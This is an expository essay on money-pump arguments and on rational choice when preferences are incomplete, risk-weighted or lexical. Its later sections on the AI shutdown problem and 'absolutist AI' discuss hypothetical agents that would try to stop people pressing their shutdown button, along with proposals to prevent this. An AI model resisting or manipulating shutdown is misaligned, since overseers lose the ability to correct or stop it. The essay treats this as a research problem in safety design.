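In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for agents with gaps, and *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses it at length. The woman has the egg, and the stranger offers her the album in exchange. If she accepts, he then offers to swap them back for a one-dollar fee. She knows about both offers in advance.

Accepting the first offer goes against none of her preferences. Accepting the second doesn't either, because a dollar is too little to give her a preference between the options. But if she accepts both, she ends up with the egg and a dollar less, which is worse by her preferences than keeping the egg.

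Unlike the professor, who prefers what he gets at every swap and so trades his way round the circle, the woman has no preference for accepting either offer. She can keep the egg, or take the album and keep that, without going against any of her preferences. Gustafsson tries to strengthen the argument with principles of precaution, under which, roughly, an agent should avoid a later choice where it might permissibly make itself worse off and could not make itself better off. But the woman will make that later choice herself, and if she can count on herself to refuse the second offer, she has nothing to guard against.

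Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard pump for transitivity fails if rational agents can have incomplete preferences. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. She would pay to go from C to B and from B to A, but she has no need to swap A for C, so she need never start the cycle. On Gustafsson's account, the pump works again if her preferences are complete but indeterminate, meaning that she ranks A against C but there is no fact about how she ranks them.

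### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that agents with gaps should never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, the woman can accept the album, but she can't then pay a dollar for the egg, because she turned down the egg without the fee.

The policy never makes her act against a strict preference. Suppose she can take X now, or move on and choose between Y and Z, and she prefers Y to Z. The policy would forbid Y only if Y were worse than X. Since Z is worse than Y, Z would also be worse than X by transitivity. She would have foreseen that moving on could only lead to something worse than X, so she would have taken X and never faced the choice between Y and Z. The same reasoning applies to decision trees with more outcomes.

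The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming and that she can use backward induction. Thornley thinks these assumptions are fair. If she loses a dollar because she didn't know about the second offer, or couldn't think two steps ahead, the loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with her preferences.

The policy protects her from losses but not from missed gains. Suppose the stranger's second offer is the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. If she refuses the first offer, she keeps the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley's fuller rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule after a similar rule for agents with several probability functions, covers this case. Under this rule, she accepts the first offer because she can see that it could lead to something better than the egg. She may then keep the album or trade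 it for the egg and the dollar.

Gustafsson would reject both versions because he accepts decision-tree separability, which he takes to mean that past options should not matter. When the second offer comes, the original egg is no longer available on the old terms. If the woman had found the album in her attic, she could permissibly have paid a dollar to swap it for the egg. Separability implies that she may do the same now, so her preferences permit a loss that she could foresee.

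Thornley, who posts as EJT, replies that sticking to a plan requires much less sacrifice from the woman than from the professor. To avoid the pump, the professor must at some point turn down a contract that he strictly prefers, whereas the woman only has to let her earlier decision settle a choice between options she couldn't rank anyway. The policy still violates separability, and someone who finds that principle self-evident will count this as a fault. But Gustafsson's best argument for separability concerned agents in the professor's position and doesn't apply to the woman.

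### When chance decides which offers come

Thornley's proof covers trees without chance. Petersen extended the idea to trees with chance events in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans, which specify what the agent will do in every contingency. At each node the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and rules out any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier node. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan that it earlier considered worse than another it could have carried out. The result holds for agents that re-plan at every node, sophisticated agents and resolute agents.

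The proofs assume that the agent's preferences among plans don't change along the way. For agents that re-plan, but not for sophisticated agents, they also assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. Sophisticated agents still need the backward-looking part of the rule, because Petersen found that they can miss gains without it. Preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes from a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

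How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the stranger will offer the egg back for a dollar. The woman could plan to take the album and buy back the egg if she can. This plan is worth 5.95 on each of her two functions, while keeping the egg is worth 10 on one and 2 on the other. Neither plan is better on both functions, so Petersen's rule permits her to take the album. If the offer comes, she pays and ends up with the egg and a dollar less than if she had kept it.

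Taken literally, Thornley's policy would forbid that last step. A stricter critic could also call the plan dominated, since it never leads to anything she prefers to the egg and sometimes leads to something worse. Petersen can answer that the plan gave her a real chance of getting the album, which is better than the egg in one respect she cares about.

### A contract that closes the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by filling those gaps. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. In his example, traders who each maximize utility can form a financial market that nobody can exploit but that has no utility function of its own. He changed his mind after discussions with the AI researcher Nate Soares.

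In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping, so as a pair they behave like an agent with two utility functions. The table gives their utilities. Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 50 and anchovy on 50. On 10 of the mushroom evenings someone offers anchovy, and on 20 of the anchovy evenings someone offers pepperoni.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Evenings without a contract | Expected evenings with a contract |
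|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so no swaps happen. Before the first evening, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on anchovy and David tosses a coin once to decide whether he gives up his veto on pepperoni. On average, the contract adds 10 anchovy evenings and removes 10, so overall it replaces 10 evenings of mushroom with 10 of pepperoni, which both prefer. David's expected total rises from 200 to 210 and John's from 150 to 160.

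The same trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The sweetening test detects this pattern, with the album as C. The agent can choose probabilities that keep the frequency of C constant and turn some A into B. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if no such trio exists, a single utility function describes the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to bind itself, or to change those preferences, until the gaps are gone.

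They list several weaknesses in their argument. The strangest is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The two must also expect the same offers, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. And if each has private information, they may fail to agree on a contract that would benefit them both, a familiar result in the economics of bargaining. A single agent with two utility functions would not have that last problem.

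Thornley argues that an agent has no pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences, whether or not it can foresee later offers. If John and David have mushroom and can foresee offers of anchovy and then pepperoni, an agent following the Caprice Rule will accept the anchovy without needing a contract. If they can't foresee the second offer, they don't know that they are missing anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

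A designer or a training process might still look ahead when shaping a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that a designer might gain by filling the gaps in the agent's preferences, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, an agent that takes the album can later swap it for the egg and a dollar. In the other, an agent that takes the egg can later swap it for the album and a dollar. If the agent takes the egg with probability p, it misses a gain with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. The designer would therefore gain nothing by making the agent always prefer the egg or always prefer the album.

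In the pizza example, the offers come on separate evenings, and some are more likely than others. To get the benefit of the contract without signing it, John and David would have to make a plan for all 100 evenings and stick to it. They would then trade mushroom for anchovy, and perhaps anchovy for pepperoni, as if they had ranked all three.

### Trammelling

Another objection to the policies of Thornley and Petersen is that, over many decisions, an agent following them might come to act as if it had ranked everything. Petersen calls this effect trammelling. It arises because an agent that remembers what it turned down has fewer options at each later choice. The woman who gave up the egg, for example, will now always refuse to pay a dollar to get it back, as if she preferred the album. One critic of the Caprice Rule suggested that it does complete the agent's preferences, but only as each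 decision comes up.

Petersen's reply begins with the difference between what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it happens to choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay. This doesn't mean that it ever preferred hay to water, and it could have gone to the water instead. An agent that knows the possible offers likewise picks a plan at the start, and carrying out the plan doesn't remove any gaps its preferences had when it chose.

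Unforeseen offers are harder for the policy to handle. If the woman gives up the egg for the album, expecting no more offers, and the stranger then offers the egg back for a dollar, she must keep the album under the policy, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen shows that this happens only when new options appear, and that the restriction is limited. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two within a class but never two from different classes, then it can always choose freely among the best options of the different classes, however many decisions it has made.

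The assumption about classes is strong, and the egg and the album don't satisfy it. The woman would probably prefer the album plus a million dollars to the egg, so she can compare that package with both the egg and the album alone, even though she can't compare the egg with the album. The limit therefore applies best to an agent that still can't compare two such options however much one of them is improved. Petersen's proofs for unforeseen offers also leave out chance events.

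Wentworth objected that the agent's behavior is what matters in practice, and that after picking a plan the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. On his view, Petersen has moved all of the trammelling to the first moment rather than preventing it.

Petersen answered that treating the agent's preferences as complete would lead to wrong predictions about other choices. Suppose the agent is equally ready to pick the album or the egg plus a dollar. An observer who takes this for indifference will predict that it will always pick the album plus a dollar over the egg plus a dollar, but it may still pick the egg plus a dollar. Thornley describes an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for an improved B. The Caprice Rule allows this sequence, but no complete preferences could produce it.

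These examples show that the gaps can make a visible difference, but not that the difference persists in a very capable agent that plans far ahead and has many opportunities to trade. Wentworth and Petersen came close to agreeing on a test: an agent still has its gap, in the sense that matters, if it won't pay to switch from either option to the other but will pay to improve each. At the time of their exchange, Petersen had not yet worked out whether his rule passes this test when combined with Thornley's other conditions.

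### Building gaps into AI on purpose

The test matters to Wentworth and Thornley because of what researchers call the shutdown problem. They want an AI agent that does its work well and neither prevents people from pressing its shutdown button nor causes them to press it. Thornley argues that complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose the agent prefers writing a good report to writing a poor one. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the poor report, it must prefer the good report to shutdown, so it may try to stop people from pressing the button. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the good report, it must prefer shutdown to the poor report, so it may try to get them to press it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can lack a preference between shutdown and either report, for the same reason that a dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album.

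Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. Such an agent would rank two ways of spending an hour but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. This lack of preference is not enough to stop the agent from disabling the button, since an agent that can't rank two options might choose either. Thornley adds further conditions and proves that an agent meeting all of them maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. It then has no reason to give anything up to change those probabilities.

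Thornley and colleagues tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), with agents that move around a small grid. They gave an agent less reward the more often it ran for the same length of time, so it did best by varying the length at random while still doing its task well at each length. The agents learned to do both, which shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choice, though in a setting far simpler than those where shutdown is a worry.

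*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the gaps are necessary. Thornley's argument assumes that an agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. But an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish between blocking the button against their instructions and leaving it alone, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent could prefer to keep running and still let people switch it off. Thornley has said of a related proposal that we can't assume an AI will want what people really want, because getting it to do so is difficult. So gaps would be most useful for agents whose training has failed to make them care about people's wishes but has succeeded in giving them the gaps.

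People can't always rank every pair of options either, and this affects AI systems that learn from their choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that developers of language models usually show a person two answers and make her pick the better one, even if she can't compare them. If she can't, she may pick the other answer when she sees the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine which assumes her preferences are complete will then treat her as less than fully rational, which can make it less likely to leave decisions to her. They recommend that the machine allow for incomplete preferences.

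## Agents that break the independence or continuity axiom

The woman with the egg does not rank some pairs of options. Other agents can rank every pair of lotteries, without cycles, and still not maximize expected utility, because their preference between two lotteries depends on what they have in common. The standard example is the full version of the puzzle Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais choices

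Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The table shows what each of four lotteries pays.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, gives the short piece of algebra showing that no utility function allows both. Preferring the sure million requires

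u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0).

Subtracting 0.89·u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0).

Preferring the 10% chance to the 11% chance requires

0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0) > 0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0),

and subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides leaves exactly the opposite of the previous inequality.

The conflict with independence comes from tickets 12 to 100. They pay $1 million under each of the top two lotteries and nothing under the bottom two, so they give no reason to prefer one lottery in a pair over the other. On tickets 1 to 11, the top pair has the same payoffs as the bottom pair. An agent that ignores what its options share must therefore take the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times.

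The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks the choices people usually make are rational and the theory should change. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two other responses: calling the choices irrational, or describing the outcomes more finely, for example by including regret, so that the choices no longer conflict with the theory. But regret doesn't cover every case. Suppose a donor is choosing on behalf of a charity, and neither she nor the charity will ever find out which lottery she turned down. Nobody will feel regret, yet she may still want to guarantee the charity its million.

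### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, a generalization of a theory that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out as follows. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's value is then

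u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least it can get. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of the improvement. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. An agent that is cautious about risk has a function such as r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability.

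With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, the four lotteries come out like this:

| Lottery | Risk-weighted value | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent makes both of the usual choices, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities takes the riskier lottery both times. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes the theory as giving each outcome a weight that depends on its probability and on the probability of doing strictly better. In the mixed gamble, the 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, which is almost twice its probability. The 10% chance of $5 million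 gets a weight of only 0.01.

Expected-utility theory can describe caution too, but only by making each extra dollar worth less than the one before. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which this seems to miss a difference between two people. Both would rather have one cup of coffee than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy both cups equally but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected-utility theory has to describe both people by making the second cup worth less than the first. In Buchak's theory, the person who enjoys both cups can have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two cups, and still value the coin toss at only 0.5² × 2 = 0.5.

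The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. The risk-weighted agent can refuse the first bet without refusing the second. If its utility equals its wealth in dollars and r(p) = p², the first bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50, so the agent refuses it. But it accepts the second bet if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

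An agent that follows Buchak's theory can't always simplify a decision by leaving out unrelated uncertainty. Suppose the agent will gain 10 units of utility if an unrelated coin toss lands heads. The sure million is now worth 1 + ¼ × 10 = 3.5, and the mixed gamble is worth about 3.54. The agent now prefers the mixed gamble, although the coin is equally likely to help it whichever lottery it picks. It still prefers the 10% chance to the 11% chance, so it no longer makes the Allais choices. An expected-utility maximizer would add 5 to the value of every option and choose as before.

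The philosopher Rachael Briggs has argued that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions, and Richard Pettigrew has argued that expected-utility theory can capture their preferences after all. Both conclude that only expected-utility maximizers are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that neither argument succeeds. As the coin toss shows, risk-weighting does make decisions harder in practice, because everyone faces many uncertainties at once, but the extra work doesn't by itself make it irrational.

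### Paying to keep to the plan

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the Allais choices into a two-stage problem. Suppose the organizers first announce whether the ticket is one of numbers 12 to 100. If it is, the agent gets $1 million. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

Before the announcement, planning to take the $1 million amounts to choosing the sure million, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing the mixed gamble. The risk-weighted agent plans to take the money, because it values the sure million at 1 and the mixed gamble at 0.9901. But if it learns that the ticket isn't numbered 12 to 100, it values the gamble on its own at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it now prefers the gamble it had planned to refuse.

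A sophisticated agent foresees that if it does nothing, it will end up with the mixed gamble, worth 0.9901. Signing a contract that commits it to taking the $1 million would give it a value of 1, minus the utility it loses by paying for the contract. It will therefore accept a loss of up to 0.0099 units of utility, which means paying up to $9,900 if utility rises linearly with money over the first million. Buying the contract is a dominated strategy, since the agent could have refused it, taken the $1 million at the choice node and kept the $9,900 whichever ticket came up. The money pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* works in the same way.

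Another person who makes the Allais choices might still prefer the certain $1 million after the announcement. That person has a conflict when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, because they plan to gamble but prefer the certain $1 million once they reach the choice node, like the agent in the opening section who paid $5 for a contract. The choice node is the same in both trees. So if an agent has a strict preference there, and that preference depends only on the options still open, the agent must abandon its plan in one of the trees.

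Gustafsson has a further pump that doesn't depend on what the agent prefers at that node. It begins with a coin toss:

- If the coin lands heads, the agent holds the 11% chance of $1 million and can swap it for the 10% chance of $5 million for $10.
- If the coin lands tails, the agent holds the mixed gamble and can swap it for the sure million for $10.

An agent with the Allais preferences will pay for either swap. But before the toss, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. If it plans to make both swaps, its chances stay the same and it is $10 poorer. A sophisticated agent can see that it will pay the $10 however the coin lands, so it will pay $5 in advance to stop the offers. It could have had the same chances for free by refusing every offer.

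The pump also works against another common violation of independence, which Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, but would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. Suppose such a person holds a bet on "red or yellow" if a coin lands heads and on "black" if it lands tails. Whatever the color of the ball, exactly one side of the coin wins, so the overall chance of winning is 50%. The person will pay to swap these bets for "black or yellow" on heads and "red" on tails, even though the overall chance is still exactly 50%.

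### Whether risks already borne still count

Hammond's 1988 argument for independence rests on a principle he calls consequentialism (distinct from the ethical theory of that name), which says that an agent's choices should depend only on the consequences it can bring about, not on the shape of the decision tree. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. In one tree, it has a probability p of reaching a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets C. If it reaches the choice, A and B are the only consequences left, so it takes A, just as it would if it had faced that choice from the start. So in the whole tree, it gets A with probability p and C otherwise. Now suppose it chooses directly between this lottery and the same lottery with B in place of A. The available consequences are the same as in the tree, so it must choose the lottery with A, as independence requires. Hammond later derived independence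 again from a condition about avoiding regrettable consequences.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum post, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for centuries before finding that other geometries do without it. According to the post, Hammond's result shows that an agent that breaks independence must give up either dynamic consistency or the principle that only the options still open matter. The post correctly adds that an agent that gives up the principle can follow its plans and can't be money-pumped. It also says sophisticated agents can't be money-pumped because they never abandon a plan, but a sophisticated agent pays $9,900 for something it could have had for free, which counts as being pumped by Gustafsson's definition.

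In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina gave up the same principle. He argued that a risk the agent has already borne still counts after it is over. When the agent hears that its ticket isn't one of numbers 12 to 100, it should still compare the complete lotteries it faced at the start. The comparison is still 1 against 0.9901, so it takes the $1 million and never needs a contract. When tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the comparison is 0.0121 against 0.02, and the agent gambles. It chooses differently at two nodes with identical options because it bore different risks before reaching them.

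Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. Her son loses the toss and asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to her daughter. Hammond's principle supports the son, because the options still open are tossing again and giving the treat to the daughter. Most parents would say that he already had his chance in the first toss.

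This reply is persuasive when the risk was part of a fair procedure, but it is harder to apply to a lifetime of unrelated gambles. An agent that considers the tickets it might have drawn a minute ago needs some reason not to consider every accident it escaped last year, and it can't remember them all.

Edward McClennen's resolute agent makes the same choices as Machina's, but according to Lotito the two solutions are formally different. Machina's agent wants to take the $1 million at the choice node, because its preference there takes account of the earlier risk. McClennen's agent may prefer the gamble at that point but takes the money because it had already decided to.

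Gustafsson objects, as he did to the professor's rule, that the resolute agent acts against its own preference. A defender of McClennen can answer that sticking to plans leaves the agent richer, since the resolute agent ends up with the full million while the sophisticated agent pays for a contract. Gustafsson replies that this saving was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the choice node the agent can gain nothing more from having saved the $9,900, and it now has an option it likes better than the $1 million.

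On two other versions of resoluteness, adopting a plan either changes the agent's later preferences or makes the agent unable to depart from the plan. Gustafsson points out that adopting a plan in this way is then a further option, which the original tree doesn't contain. Someone who adds it to the tree can also attach a cost high enough that the agent won't choose it, and the pump then works again.

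In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the case against such agents fails whether or not they care about lotteries in their own right. If an agent does, as someone might value the security of a sure thing apart from the money, a critic can't show that its choices over time are irrational just by looking at the money it ends up with. If it cares about lotteries only as ways of getting outcomes, its preference for the gamble at the choice node is not one of its ends, and it can set that preference aside to avoid the loss without adopting independence.

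Thoma's argument weakens Gustafsson's objection considerably. A person who refuses food she likes in order to keep to a diet gives up something she wants. But the agent in the tree wants money, and its attitude to risk gives it no reason to value one particular sum over another. Gustafsson can still insist that an agent's preference, all things considered, should settle what it does now. But that is a claim about what rationality is, and the loss of $9,900 doesn't prove it, because the resolute agent doesn't lose anything.

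### Paying not to know

An agent that breaks independence may also turn down free information. Suppose the risk-weighted agent has to choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble, and a friend who has seen the ticket offers to say whether its number is above 11. If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, the agent will choose the gamble, which is then worth 1.65. Accepting the offer therefore leads to the same results as choosing the mixed gamble, worth 0.9901. Without the information, the agent would take the sure million, worth 1, so a sophisticated agent would pay the friend not to tell it.

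The agent expects to use the friend's information in a way it now considers too risky, since listening will cost it a million dollars one time in 100. It doesn't think that the friend is lying or that the truth will upset it.

An expected-utility maximizer has no such reason to refuse. The expected utility it assigns to any fixed choice now is the average of the expected utilities it would assign to that choice after each possible answer. By picking the best option after each answer, it does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring the friend. The statistician I. J. Good published a version of this argument in 1967. The argument fails for the risk-weighted agent because a lottery's value before the answer is not the average of its values afterward.

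Resolute agents, and agents that follow Machina, can safely listen, because they will take the $1 million whatever they hear. The aversion to information therefore comes from both breaking independence and judging each situation afresh. *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill 2013) goes further and argues, against the standard view, that information can have negative value for agents that depart from expected utility only when it would get in the way of something else they were going to learn.

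### Fairness between the parts of an agent

The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence because of fairness. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 forum post, explains his proposal. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, as the woman with the egg does, but it combines them in a way that ranks every pair of lotteries. It calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the geometric mean of the results. With two functions of equal weight, this means choosing the lottery with the highest product of the two expected utilities.

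In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, choose a city together. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. The utilities in the table are illustrative.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
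| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

If California were not an option, Alice and Bob would choose Boston. But with an 80% chance of an offer in California, they plan to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come. This violates independence, since the chance of California is the same whether their fallback is Boston or Atlanta. They reason that the plan is already very good for Bob, so Alice should get her way if the offer doesn't come.

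Suppose the offer doesn't come, and someone then proposes to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they consider only the two cities still available, they will pay. Garrabrant's couple refuse because they still take into account the possibility in which Bob went to California, just as Machina's mother still takes the coin toss into account. Updateless decision theory extends this idea to other kinds of choice.

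The couple may also prefer a lottery to every sure outcome. If California is not an option, a 25% chance of Atlanta and a 75% chance of Boston gives Alice an expected utility of 1.25 and Bob 2.5. The product is 3.125, which is higher than the product for either city. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities and can't exceed the highest of them.

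The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that counts against this way of combining preferences. If Alice, Bob and the couple as a unit all satisfy the four axioms, and the couple is indifferent whenever both partners are, then the couple's utility must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's. Defenders of independence can conclude that multiplying utilities is a method for settling disputes and not a way for one agent to have preferences. But the theorem assumes that the couple satisfies independence, which Garrabrant denies.

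Multiplying utilities also requires the couple to agree on what counts as zero for each partner. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles every product and so leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 10 to all of them can change the ranking, even though the new numbers represent the same preferences. Garrabrant's case is strongest for agents whose parts have some claim to fair treatment, such as families or committees. It is less clear that a person's wish for a quiet life is treated unfairly if her ambition wins every time.

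### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

One of Gustafsson's examples of someone who violates the remaining axiom, continuity, is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. She compares the chances of death first and counts candy bars only to break ties. This is called lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same.

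In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that an agent satisfying the three axioms other than continuity can be represented by a list of utilities compared lexically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects such lists with outcomes of infinite value, as in Pascal's argument that any chance of eternal life outweighs every earthly good. In Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, the consequentialist argument also leads to a lexical form of expected utility when probabilities can be infinitely small.

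Gustafsson's argument for continuity is almost, but not quite, a money pump. Suppose a person has two candy bars and faces a one-in-a-trillion risk of sudden death. She would give up half a bar to remove the risk, even if the risk were a billion times smaller. An exploiter can therefore get half a bar from her even as the chance that he provides anything of value approaches zero. Gustafsson admits that a ban on such payments may be less plausible than a ban on paying for what one could have kept for free. The person does get a lower risk of death, which is what she cares about most, so someone who finds her priorities reasonable will also find the payment reasonable.

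Her priorities cause more trouble in ordinary life, where almost every act changes the risk of death a little, so ties in that risk almost never happen and the candy bars almost never matter. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a way around this for AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Barrington argues for such constraints because an AI that wants to kill millions of people is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have discovered that the killing is justified. A constraint could also forbid the system to interfere with its shutdown button, even if the system would prefer that nobody pressed it.

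Barrington's system multiplies the seriousness of each possible breach of duty by its probability and rounds the total. It chooses the act with the least serious rounded total and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest tenth. A one-in-a-million risk of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the system may drive. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people comes to −1,000, which rounding doesn't remove. A rule that ignored small probabilities would ignore both risks.

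The rounding breaks independence as well as continuity. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is the loaded one, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew the gun would fire, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if he knew it wouldn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But because he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and the many lives at stake then make pulling the trigger the better choice.

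Like the risk-weighted agent, Ronnie has a reason to avoid free information. Before he finds out whether the gun will fire, he thinks it better to pull the trigger. If he finds out, he won't pull it, whatever the answer, and many people may die, so he would rather not know.

Rounding also lets the system split up a forbidden risk. It could perform 100 acts that each have a 1% chance of killing someone. Each of those chances would round to zero, but together the acts would have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risks. The system would then have to keep track of the risks it has already taken, and what it may do now would depend on them as well as on the options still open.

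Barrington defends absolutists against the charge of irrationality by arguing that money pumps show only that an agent ends up with a worse outcome, and absolutists don't judge acts by their outcomes alone. This is a fair answer when the agent gives up value to keep a duty. It is less convincing for Ronnie's refusal to look, because his duty not to kill doesn't require him to stay ignorant.

Some researchers expect that training would remove such constraints from a capable system because the constraints reduce its reward. Barrington answers that how much they reduce it depends on what the designers reward. Designers could penalize a medical system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Or they could train one module to propose acts and another to veto those with unacceptable risks, so that the first module gains nothing by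 proposing an act the second will block.

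## The computational cost of maximizing expected utility exactly

The agents in the earlier sections always knew what their preferences recommended. Some of them worked through a whole decision tree before acting, and we assumed that this took no time or effort. For a real agent, it can take a great deal of both. Suppose a woman is packing for a long trip and has to decide which of 20 items to take. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, she can find the best combination by deciding on each item separately. But if some values do depend on each other, as when an umbrella makes a raincoat less useful, separate decisions may not lead her to the best combination, and each additional item doubles the number of combinations she has to compare.

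Economists use the term choice bracketing for splitting a large decision into parts and deciding each with little or no regard to the others. A narrow bracketer decides one part at a time, while a broad bracketer considers all the parts together.

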